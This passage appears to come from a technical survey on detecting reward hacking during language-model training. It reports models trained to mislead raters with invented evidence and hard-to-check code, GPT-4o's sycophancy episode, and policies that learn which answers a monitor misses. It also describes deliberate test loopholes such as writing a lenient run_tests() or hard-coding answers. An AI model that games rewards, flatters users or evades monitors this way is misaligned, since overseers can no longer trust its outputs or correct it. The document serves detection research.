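The two false positive rates in that example are rounded from an experiment with human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known correct answers, so they could tell when a rater was wrong. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test in the dataset.

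The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and gave raters answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. To judge the programs, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
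|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three setups. In the first, the raters ended up less accurate than chance.

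Careless raters don't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Nor do a few gullible people, since 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after training. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because only ten people took part.

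When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward in a further run, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem in the main runs. The wrong answers in those runs had become harder to check. Arguments had fewer internal contradictions and more convincing invented evidence, and programs were harder to read. One incorrect program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, yet its rater could easily find the mistake.

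A developer who reads a few samples at each checkpoint is also a rater with limited time, so spot checks can fail in the same way. Activation-based detectors may not catch what spot checks miss, since a probe that detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did little better than chance on these programs.

The comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it shows that approval and correctness can diverge, but not at which step they do. The programming run also used a test-based reward instead of a learned reward model. Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. The resulting reward matched human verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

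### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, especially those of behaviour, and the small share of users given the new model in an A/B test had seemed to like it.

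Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also lists thumbs ratings among the metrics it reads in A/B tests. So the A/B tests partly measured a reaction that training had just begun to reward, which made a good result weaker evidence of quality than before.

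The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. Of the checks OpenAI describes, only the testers' impressions gave a warning before release. It is harder to say how much weight such impressions deserve, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

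After the episode, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, gave more weight to spot checks, and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already announced changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. A dedicated sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure, but general impressions and open-ended checks remain useful for noticing failures that nobody has thought to test for.

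### Stress tests for the evaluator

A team can test an evaluator by changing answers in ways whose effect on quality it already knows. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) develop this idea for both reinforcement learning and language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. For a language model, the team starts with a sample of answers from a checkpoint and the judge's scores for them. It then makes two altered copies of each answer, one with a different format but the same content, and one with the same format but worse content. The judge scores both copies, and the team compares how far each change moved the score.

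Suppose the judge rates versions of an answer about removing a wine stain on a scale of 10. The plain copy leaves out the headings, praise and confident closing lines. The damaged copy keeps them, but its advice is to use hot water.

| Version of the answer | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Same content, plain format | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Same format, damaged content | 3.5 | 7.6 |

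At the early checkpoint, changing the format lowers the score by 0.2 points, and making the advice dangerous lowers it by 2.5. At the later checkpoint, changing the format lowers the score by 2.5 points, and making the advice dangerous lowers it by only 0.4. Between the two checkpoints, the original score rises by 2 points, while the score of the plain copies falls by 0.3. Because the plain-copy score can fall during this kind of gaming, a team that plots it at every checkpoint can compare other signals against that fall.

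Singhal and colleagues compare answers within length buckets for a similar purpose, but they only sort existing answers by length. Editing the answers also lets a team test tone, layout and flattery. For 200 answers, the team needs 400 edited copies and 600 verdicts from the judge, which is practical at each checkpoint but not at each training step.

The rewrites need checking, because one meant to change only the format may also lose content. If one rewrite in ten drops an essential step and loses 3 points, the plain rewrites will score 0.3 points lower on average even with a perfect judge. People should read a sample of the originals alongside their rewrites before relying on the averages. If another language model does the rewriting, its error rate may also change as the policy's style changes, so the check needs to be repeated.

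A drop in score when an answer's formatting is removed doesn't always mean gaming, because formatting can help readers. Numbered steps, for example, are easier to follow while someone is scrubbing a shirt. How much the drop grows during training is more informative than its size at any single checkpoint. Having people compare the original answers with the plain copies can show how far they share the evaluator's preference for formatting.

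Format edits also leave false content in place. Wen and colleagues' models won approval with invented evidence, which would remain after a rewrite into plain prose, so the answer would keep its high score and pass the test. Removing the evidence might lower the score, but that would look like appropriate sensitivity to content. A stress test for this failure would have to replace true claims with equally confident false ones and check whether the judge's score falls. The team would need to know which claims were true.

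### Two judges and their noise

When a policy has learned one judge's quirks, a different kind of judge may not share them, so the two judges' scores can start to diverge. This disagreement doesn't show which judge is right.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges share mistakes, as the evaluators in Afrin and Shihab's tests did. Wang and colleagues point out that when AI judges supply the preference labels, the reward inherits the judges' blind spots and biases. A second judge should therefore not help produce those labels, and it should differ from the first as much as possible, as a held-out reward model should.

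Before interpreting a disagreement between the two judges, a team has to know how much the scores vary by chance. If nothing changes between two checkpoints and only independent noise moves the judges' averages, they will move in opposite directions half the time. If an alarm also requires each average to move by more than two of its own standard errors, noise alone will set it off about once in a thousand comparisons.

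Repeated sampling measures the judge's share of this noise. The team asks the judge to score the same answer several times and takes the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma_J$. The policy adds its own variation, because it writes a different answer each time it sees the prompt. Let $\sigma_A$ be the spread due to that. If a team scores $n$ answers per checkpoint to the same set of prompts and takes $m$ verdicts on each, the standard error of the change between two checkpoints is

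$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_A^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{m}\right)}$$

With $\sigma_A = 1.2$, $\sigma_J = 1.0$ and 200 prompts with one answer each, the standard error is 0.16 points if each answer gets one verdict. Four verdicts per answer reduce it only to 0.13, whereas using the same 800 verdicts on four different answers to each prompt reduces it to 0.08. Repeating verdicts on a small subset to estimate $\sigma_J$, and using the remaining verdicts on new answers, is therefore better.

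Some teams run the judge with random sampling switched off, so it returns the same score every time and the measured noise is zero. The score may still depend on trivial details, such as which of two answers comes first. Swapping the order or rewording the judge's instructions will show whether it does.

Repeating an evaluation does not expose a judge's bias, however many times it is done. A judge that adds 2 points for a confident closing line will add them every time, so averaging will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

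### A small set of human-rated anchors

To detect a shared bias, a team needs some evidence about quality that doesn't come from the judges. An anchor set is a small collection of answers that both people and the judge have rated. The average difference between their ratings estimates the judge's bias, and a team can subtract that estimate from the judge's average over a much larger sample:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(J_k - H_k\big)$$

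Here $J$ is the judge's score and $H$ is the human score. The first sum covers all $N$ answers, and the second covers only the $n$ anchors. Suppose an early checkpoint has a judge average of 6.0 and a bias of 0.2, meaning that people rate the anchors 0.2 points lower than the judge on average. Its corrected quality is 5.8. A later checkpoint has a judge average of 8.0 and a bias of 2.9, so its corrected quality is 5.1. The judge's curve has risen by 2 points, but the corrected curve has fallen by 0.7, so the run again has a $t_{\text{fall}}$.

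A fixed set of old anchor answers can show that the judge has changed, for example because its provider has updated the model, but not that the policy has learned to game the judge, since the set contains none of the policy's new answers. To detect gaming, people have to rate some answers from each checkpoint under examination.

A small anchor set can detect only widespread gaming. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across answers, 100 anchors per checkpoint can detect a growth in bias of about 0.42 points at two standard errors. But if only 5% of answers are gamed and the judge overrates each by 2 points, the average bias grows by 0.1 points, and detecting that would take about 1,800 anchors per checkpoint.

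Choosing the anchors deliberately helps detect rare gaming. People can rate the answers whose scores have risen most since the previous checkpoint, or those on which two judges differ most. Such a sample is more likely to include gamed answers, but it doesn't represent the whole batch, so the team can use its average in the formula only after adjusting each answer's weight for its chance of being selected. Even without that adjustment, the team can read the sample for examples of gaming.

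The people who rate anchors can be fooled too, as Wen and colleagues' raters were. Collecting more quick ratings won't fix this, since the same error would recur in all of them. The correct answers in Wen's reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit, and an anchor set needs something closer to that standard. Fifty answers that specialists have checked against references may be more useful than several hundred quick preferences. Careful checking is easier for a program or a question about a text than for advice on a personal problem, where specialists may disagree about what a good answer is.

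### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

A team with a signal that detects bad answers may want to add it to the reward as a penalty. The signal then becomes another evaluator that the policy can learn to game, so a falling alarm rate no longer shows that the bad behaviour has stopped.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested monitors for reward hacking on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs per setup. On coding tasks where the model could cheat, it still hacked the reward in most runs under simple penalties from either an activation probe or a language-model judge. The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during training.

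A comparison with simulated monitors suggests why. The researchers created these monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern a policy could learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose initial accuracy was the same or higher. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of answer, and a policy that produces more of those answers can avoid the penalty. In RLHF, too, knowing which answers a monitor gets wrong is probably more useful than knowing how many.

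More capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved accuracy late in training for one judge and reduced it for another. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed hacking better but also gave the policy more opportunity to learn what the monitor misses.

Redesigned monitors worked better than the simple ones in two other settings. In a medical chat task, the model earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In a task of writing short biographies, it was rewarded for detail, which encouraged it to invent facts. In some versions of the redesigned training, the rate of hacking returned to what it was before training. These results are encouraging because both faults also occur in RLHF. But they come from one small model and from rewards with a known loophole, and a team usually doesn't know in advance which loophole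 its learned reward model contains.

Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest answers doesn't necessarily stop the policy from gaming it. Wang and colleagues argue that policies and evaluators often adapt to each other until they settle on shared blind spots. A monitor that isn't part of the reward is a better check on whether that has happened, though it can also lose accuracy if it shares the evaluator's blind spots. Human-rated anchors can likewise become less reliable as a check if a team adds them to the reward model's training data, so the team then needs new ones for measurement.

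Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a held-out monitor also makes the monitor less independent, though much less so than training against it does. Suppose a team compares 120 checkpoints of equal quality, and each score has a standard error of 0.15 points. The highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.4 points on average. Scoring the selected checkpoint again with new answers and ratings removes this upward bias.

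## What did a direct test across PPO and DPO runs find?

Abahana recorded many of the signals covered so far in one set of PPO and DPO runs, then tested whether they could predict on which prompts the policy would hack its reward next. A simple model predicted this well above chance, but its most useful input was an outside judge's earlier score, and noise in the scores could explain much of its success. The DPO runs hardly changed between checkpoints, so the study doesn't show whether DPO is safer than PPO.

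The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The 12 training settings were eight versions of PPO, two of DPO and two sets of results from fine-tuned reference models. For each checkpoint, Abahana logged the proxy reward, the reward model's uncertainty (estimated with Monte Carlo dropout), an approximate KL divergence, and the length, variety and repetition of the answers. Two outside judges, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

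The 61 rows of checkpoint results gave 31 transitions from one checkpoint to a later one. For 30 of these, Abahana could also compare the answers to the same 64 prompts one by one, for a total of 1,920 prompt-level transitions.

### Sorting changes by their signs

The table gives the number of transitions in each of the six classes.

| Class | Proxy reward | Primary judge's score | Checkpoint averages | Single prompts |
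|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises | 7 | 100 |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | 4 | 127 |
| Optimisation collapse | Falls | Falls | 5 | 99 |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises | 6 | 122 |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 748 |
| Mixed or ambiguous | Any other combination | Any other combination | 9 | 724 |

One example in the reward hacking class came from a prompt about tax software. At step 1,000 of a PPO run, the policy named the real products H&R Block and TurboTax. At step 1,200 it described "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which it had apparently made up. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the primary judge's score fell from 6 to 2 and the second judge's from 7 to 4.

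Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.177 means a 54% chance that people prefer the new answer, so the reward model rated the two almost equally. By default, though, any change above 0.00000001 counts as a rise or a fall. When Abahana required changes of at least 0.2, the number of hacked prompts dropped from 127 to 86. That threshold would exclude the tax answer, although its advice had become much worse. Setting a higher threshold for the judge than for the proxy would keep such cases and still remove small fluctuations. Among the checkpoint averages, all four cases of reward hacking disappeared at a threshold of 0.1.

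The directions of change alone are weak evidence that training against the proxy caused the fall in quality. Both scores changed in 448 of the prompt-level transitions. Abahana counted 127 of these in which the proxy score rose and the judge's score fell, close to the roughly 115 expected if the two directions were unrelated. Either the scores are noisy, or the reward model hardly tracked helpfulness in these runs.

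Noise is a serious possibility, because Abahana took only one verdict per answer from each judge and doesn't report the judges' sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the average spread of a judge's repeated scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score single answers ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

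If a judge gives its usual score 75% of the time and the next lower score the rest of the time, two scores for an unchanged answer will differ 37.5% of the time. In half of those cases, the second score will be lower. If the proxy rises on half of the prompts, judge noise alone would put about 9% of all prompts in the reward hacking class.

Turning off random sampling does not fully solve the problem. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three judges whether summaries were consistent with their sources. For every judge, the majority of three sampled verdicts matched human labels better than a single verdict without sampling, by 1.4 to 3 percentage points.

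### Hacking rates with and without an uncertainty penalty

Aggressive PPO, which had no KL penalty, showed reward hacking in 14.45% of its 256 prompt-level transitions (95% interval 10.16% to 18.75%), the highest rate in the study. Abahana also tested uncertainty-penalised PPO, which subtracts a multiple of the reward model's uncertainty from the reward. In the same aggressive setup, the rates were 11.33% and 10.94% at the two penalty strengths tested.

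The penalty reduced the number of hacked transitions from 37 to 29 or 28. Abahana acknowledges that the intervals for these reductions include zero. Differences of this size would exceed two standard errors only with roughly 700 to 900 independent answers per method.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Abahana computed them with a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the result varies. But each prompt appears in four transitions of the same run, and the hacked transitions concentrate on certain prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that such groups break the independence a bootstrap assumes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, redraws whole groups instead of single observations. At the extreme, if all four transitions of each prompt had the same outcome, the 256 transitions would carry only as much information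 as 64, and the interval for aggressive PPO would run from about 6% to 23%.

Resampling stored answers cannot show how much the rates would change if the training were repeated. Abahana analysed existing results and did not run each method with several random seeds, so the lower rates could reflect one lucky run.

### What the averages hid

Checkpoint averages missed reward hacking entirely in 3 settings, and in some other settings they showed it at some steps but missed it at others. For example, between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, which is the opposite of reward hacking, yet 12 of the 64 prompts were in the reward hacking class. In total, 16 checkpoint transitions contained hacked prompts even though the average for the transition was in another class.

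Abahana also reports that in all 30 comparisons the most common class among the prompts differed from the class of the average. This difference is not very alarming, because an average over 64 answers nearly always moves a little, while a single answer often gets the same score twice. Most prompts therefore count as stagnant or mixed whatever the average does.

Comparing scores prompt by prompt also exposes more noise. If scores fluctuate, then in almost any transition between checkpoints, some prompts will show the proxy score rising while the judge's score falls. Judging the same checkpoint's answers several times shows how far scores fall by chance, and the prompts whose scores fall much further are the ones worth reading.

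Longer answers don't explain the hacking in these runs. Hacked transitions ended with longer answers than the others (59.3 words against 52.4), but answers in both groups had become shorter since the previous checkpoint. Final length correlated with hacking at only 0.083. This evidence is indirect because Abahana did not ask the judges to control for length.

### When the judges disagreed

The evaluator gaming flag marks transitions in which the judges' scores move in opposite directions. It can accompany any class in which the primary judge's score moves. It applied to 14 of the 31 checkpoint transitions (45.2%) but only 75 of the 1,920 prompt-level transitions (3.9%).

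The higher figure is close to the 50% that pure noise would give. The threshold check also suggests noise. Counting only changes above 0.05 points cut the number of disagreements between averages from 14 to 5, and raising the threshold to 0.1 points left only one. Changes that small carry little information on a ten-point scale with 64 prompts and one verdict per answer.

The 3.9% figure doesn't show that the judges nearly always agreed, because they can disagree about direction only when both their scores change. In the 448 transitions where the proxy score and the primary judge's score both changed, the second judge's score moved in the opposite direction to the primary judge's 56 times, or 12.5%. That is still far below half, so the judges probably responded to some of the same real changes.

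Disagreement wasn't a sign of reward hacking either. It occurred in 11.8% of hacked transitions but in 15.0% of those where the proxy and the primary judge both improved.

One flagged answer shows that the label is weak evidence of gaming. The prompt asked for someone's private address, and between steps 500 and 600 the answer drifted into irrelevant text that mentioned the *Wall Street Journal*. The primary judge lowered its score from 5.5 to 2, while the second judge raised its score from 1 to 3. The proxy reward, which training maximised, also fell, whereas gaming would have raised it. The judges may have differed over how to rate helpfulness on a request that a model should perhaps refuse.

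### Why zero hacking in the DPO rows means little

The DPO runs and the fine-tuned reference models together contributed 512 prompt-level transitions, and none counted as reward hacking. However, in 418 of them (82%), neither the proxy reward nor the primary judge's score changed. The same was true of 330 of the 1,408 transitions (23%) in the PPO settings.

Half of the 512 transitions come from the reference models, which preference training doesn't change. Even if all 256 of those are among the 418 transitions with no movement, at least 162 of the 256 DPO transitions also showed none. The policy can't hack its reward between two checkpoints if its answers stay the same. A DPO run with a higher learning rate or more training might have changed the answers and hacked the reward.

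The checkpoint averages also suggest that in four of the eight DPO and reference transitions, the policy's answers probably did not change or the stored data lacked new proxy scores. All eight transitions count as mixed, but in these four the judges' averages moved in opposite directions, so the primary judge's average must have changed. Under the classification rule, such a transition is mixed only if the average proxy reward stayed the same to about eight decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the policy had written 64 new answers. If the answers were identical, the judges' disagreement in those four transitions was entirely noise.

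A fair comparison would need to count hacked prompts when the PPO and DPO policies had drifted equally far, measured for example by KL on newly sampled answers. It would also need DPO's own signals, such as the margin, which Abahana's predictor does not use.

### The predictor in counts

The predictor is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. It estimates how likely a given prompt is to show reward hacking in the next transition. Its ten inputs all come from the checkpoint before that transition: both judges' scores and their disagreement, the proxy reward and its uncertainty, KL, answer length, two measures of word variety, and repetition.

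The model's ROC-AUC was 0.821 (chance is 0.5), which is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random hacked transition than to a random non-hacked one. The model caught 78.9% of hacked transitions (recall), and 16.7% of its alarms were correct (precision).

Reward hacking occurred in 6.6% of the prompt-level transitions. The reported rates fit a test set of 576 transitions, 38 of them hacked, with these results:

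| | Hacked in the next transition | Not hacked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| No alarm | 8 | 388 | 396 |
| Total | 38 | 538 | 576 |

A reviewer reading 180 randomly chosen transitions would find about 12 hacked ones, so the model helps reviewers find about two and a half times as many in the same time. Abahana recommends using the model to decide which prompts should get extra judge calls or human review. It would be a poor rule for stopping a run, since five out of six alarms are false. With only 38 hacked cases, sampling error also leaves the AUC uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction.

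A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had nearly the same AUC (0.813), but its precision was 0.235 and its recall 0.105. That corresponds to 17 alarms, 4 of them correct. The two models ranked the transitions about equally well, so the difference in alarms comes mainly from their thresholds.

Abahana also trained versions that could use the score changes during the transition itself. They reached AUCs of 0.974 and 1.000, but those changes define reward hacking, so these versions only check that the labels and the code are consistent.

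### Does it give an early warning?

The previous primary judge score had the largest weight in the logistic model. With the other inputs held fixed, a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of reward hacking by about 2.6. But a judge's score is itself an external quality metric, so a team using this predictor has to run the judge at every checkpoint.

The direction of this effect is also suspicious. A high judge score came before a fall, and a low proxy reward came before a rise. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern: an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even when nothing real has changed. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive its size for clinical trials. If $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are two measurements with equal spread and correlation $r$, then

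$$\mathrm{corr}(Y_1 - Y_0,\; Y_0) = -\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the change has a correlation of −0.5 with the starting value. The reward hacking label combines two such changes, so a high starting judge score and a low starting proxy reward both make the label more likely. The judges' scale adds to this effect, because an answer that already scores 1 can't score any lower.

An AUC near 0.8 isn't by itself evidence of a warning signal, because regression to the mean alone could produce it. Suppose the proxy and judge scores are normally distributed and independent of each other, and the policy never gets better or worse. If each score is also uncorrelated from one checkpoint to the next, a logistic model that uses only the two previous scores has an AUC of about 0.81. If each score's correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, the AUC is about 0.71. These figures don't show how much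 of the study's 0.821 is due to regression to the mean, because real scores have many ties and the study doesn't report their correlation between checkpoints.

The signals from inside the run contributed less, and higher reward-model uncertainty and KL were associated with lower odds of hacking, although warning signs should be associated with higher odds. Each additional standard deviation of uncertainty multiplied the odds by 0.85, and each additional standard deviation of KL multiplied them by 0.76. Abahana cautions against reading the weights causally, because the inputs overlap and each weight depends on what else is in the model. The random forest ranked KL second among its inputs, but its importance values don't show whether high or low KL raised the risk. Abahana also didn't check whether the dropout uncertainty was well calibrated or compare it with an ensemble, so a better estimate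 might have behaved differently.

The test data were not independent of the training data. Abahana split the transitions at random, keeping the share of hacked cases the same in both sets, but did not keep transitions from the same prompt or run together. Each prompt has 30 transitions, so practically every prompt in the test set also appears in the training set. The answer that ends one transition can also begin the next, which puts the same scores in both sets.

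*REFORMS* (2023), a reporting standard for research that uses machine learning, addresses the equivalent problem in medicine with a rule that all samples from one patient stay on the same side of the split. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) shows that random splits conceal this kind of leakage. The leakage raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on datasets with real change over time, but Roth does not determine how large the effect is for grouped data such as repeated prompts.

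Abahana states that the AUC describes predictions within this family of runs and may not hold for new prompts, judges, reward models or larger policies. The prompt set is too small to give a general failure rate, and the judges weren't checked against human ratings. A more informative test would hold out whole prompts and runs, then compare the full predictor with one that uses only the previous proxy and judge scores. If uncertainty, KL and the text measures improved predictions in that test, they would be adding information beyond regression to the mean.

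## How far ahead do warnings appear, and how many are false?

Published lead times range from about 15 training steps to one full round of training. They come from a few failed runs and are rarely reported with a false-alarm rate. One study forecasts the start of reward hacking before training begins, with a typical error of 11%, but only for hacks that a program can recognise.

### What a lead-time measurement needs

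When checkpoints are 200 steps apart, as in Abahana's PPO runs, a team can't measure a warning time shorter than 200 steps. If quality looks fine at step 600 and poor at step 800, an alarm at step 650 could have preceded the drop by as much as 150 steps or followed it by almost 50. Only an alarm at or before step 600 is certain to have come before the drop.

After the run, a team can find more precisely when quality fell, because storing checkpoints takes fewer resources than evaluating them. It can save a checkpoint every 25 steps, evaluate every eighth one, and go back to those in between if quality has fallen. If quality falls once and stays down, the team can locate the fall to within 25 steps with three extra evaluations, halving the interval each time. Each evaluation also needs enough samples. Verma describes one with 36 samples whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500.

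Repeats of the same recipe fail at different times, so one failed run isn't enough to show when that recipe tends to fail. *SimHack* used five real runs to predict the median start of hacking in five other runs of the same recipe, with an average error of 23.5%. Because the timing varies, a simple test of any signal is whether it predicts failure better than the step number alone does.

Estimating an alarm's false-alarm rate requires healthy runs, and a few runs without a false alarm are weak evidence that the rate is low. If an alarm stays silent in $n$ healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. That limit is 45% after five runs and 14% after 20, and it falls below 5% only after 59. By the same calculation, an alarm that caught all three failures in a study could still miss up to 63% of failures in general.

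### Leads measured in training steps

As a general guide, Verma says warnings appear 30 to 100 steps before a break in the reward curve. This range does not measure how long before a fall in quality they appear. Verma also mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A warning of a break in the reward curve would not have helped during those steps.

Verma traces the lead time to particular runs for four failed search agents, where the warning came only about 15 steps before failure. A team that counted on at least 30 steps would have reacted too late. All of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs.

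For some promising signals, no study has published how long before a fall in quality they appear. These include the training-inference mismatch, which rose before other training signals in Dong and colleagues' sabotaged runs, and latent outliers, which improved Miao and colleagues' policy when used to decide when to stop training. A warning can also come too late, as when Aphale and Liu's rule of stopping when entropy halves triggered 100 steps after one policy's peak.

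Zhao and colleagues compared failed and healthy runs, which gives a better idea of how many alarms are false. If 10 of 100 runs fail, their best monitor other than the KL threshold would raise about 4 true alarms and 18 false ones.

### Polarisation and a lead of one round

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* reports a lead over a fall in benchmark scores. The study trains a policy against rubrics, which are checklists of requirements. A judge model marks each requirement as met or unmet, and the reward $R$ is the share that an answer meets. Polarisation is the fraction of answers with extreme rewards:

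$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,R_i = 0 \ \text{ or } \ R_i \ge 0.99\,\right]$$

After each round of about 70 updates, the new policy writes its own rubrics for the next round, so a policy that has learned to exploit its reward also distorts the reward that follows. The study proposes stopping after round $n$ if polarisation exceeds $\max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter policy and the thresholds this formula implies.

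| Round | Polarisation | Threshold | Average training reward | Average score on three research benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.150 (first round) | 0.24 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.192 | 0.38 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.50 | 51.1 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.390 | 0.66 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.498 | 0.19 | No usable model |

The rule triggers after round 3, and the score collapses in round 4. By then the policy writes coherent answers that have little to do with the question, even though its training reward is the highest of the five rounds. KL gives no warning. Its final value falls from 0.310 in round 1 to 0.066 in round 4, because each round starts from the previous round's policy and KL is measured only from that policy.

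In the table, the rule gives no alarm in round 4, when the collapse occurs, because its threshold is twice a value that was already too high. A team that dismissed the first alarm would not get another until round 5. Comparing each round with the lowest earlier value would avoid this, since twice 0.054 is well below 0.249.

Only this one sequence of rounds provides evidence of a lead. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* also reports polarisation for a 14-billion-parameter policy, where it rose 2.4-fold from 0.026 in round 3, to about 0.06. That is far below the threshold of 0.15, yet the paper lists the rule as having triggered correctly. Quality began to decline in the same round, so even a working alarm would have given no advance warning. Both sequences ended badly, so they provide no basis for estimating a false-alarm rate.

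A healthy policy could also trigger the rule, because polarisation rises when a policy learns to meet every requirement and its answers score 0.99 or more. Logging the two extremes separately would show which one is growing. An ordinary reward model has no fixed minimum or maximum score, so a team using one would need another definition of extreme, such as scores outside the range that covers 98% of the reference model's answers.

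### Forecasting reward hacking before the run

Before the target run begins, *SimHack* tries to predict when hacking will take over. The researchers collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, which used 33 training recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters.

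Each environment had a deliberate loophole. In one, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would check the solution but didn't show that function, so the policy could write its own lenient version. In the other, the policy could see some example tests and hard-code their answers. Compiling earned a reward of 0.5, and passing either the full tests or the loophole's weaker check earned another 3.

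The simulator ignores the model's billions of weights. For each prompt it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, which together form the state $S_t$. At each simulated step it draws a batch of answers $B_t$ from those probabilities and updates them:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens behaviour that a prompt already produces, and $\beta$ adds behaviour learned on other prompts, so a hack can spread from one problem to another. Each sampled answer's weight depends on its reward relative to its group, as in GRPO. The simulator learns both terms from a few real runs.

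In practice, it applies the changes to log-odds, so the probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other answers. If training raises the log-odds of correct answers by 1 and of hacks by 3, both relative to other answers, hacks reach 13%. If the increase for hacks is 6 instead of 3, they reach 75%. Hacking can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become the most common response.

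### Why the initial hacking rate is not enough

In the *SimHack* runs, some policies that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than policies that hacked less. The same starting policy also reached 50% at very different times under different training recipes.

One reason is the number of answers per prompt. If 1% of answers hack, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A hack therefore appears sooner in larger groups, and GRPO then reinforces it. The order of the prompts also matters. When the easy problems came first, hacking took over earlier than under many other orderings, perhaps because correct answers to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with the hack.

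An initial hack rate can also mislead if it combines different kinds of hack. In the environment with visible tests, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. A combined initial rate would have mostly reflected the behaviour that didn't spread.

### How good the forecasts were

The headline accuracy comes from a test smaller than the full set of 325 runs. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, used it to forecast eight unseen recipes for the larger model, and compared each forecast with ten real runs.

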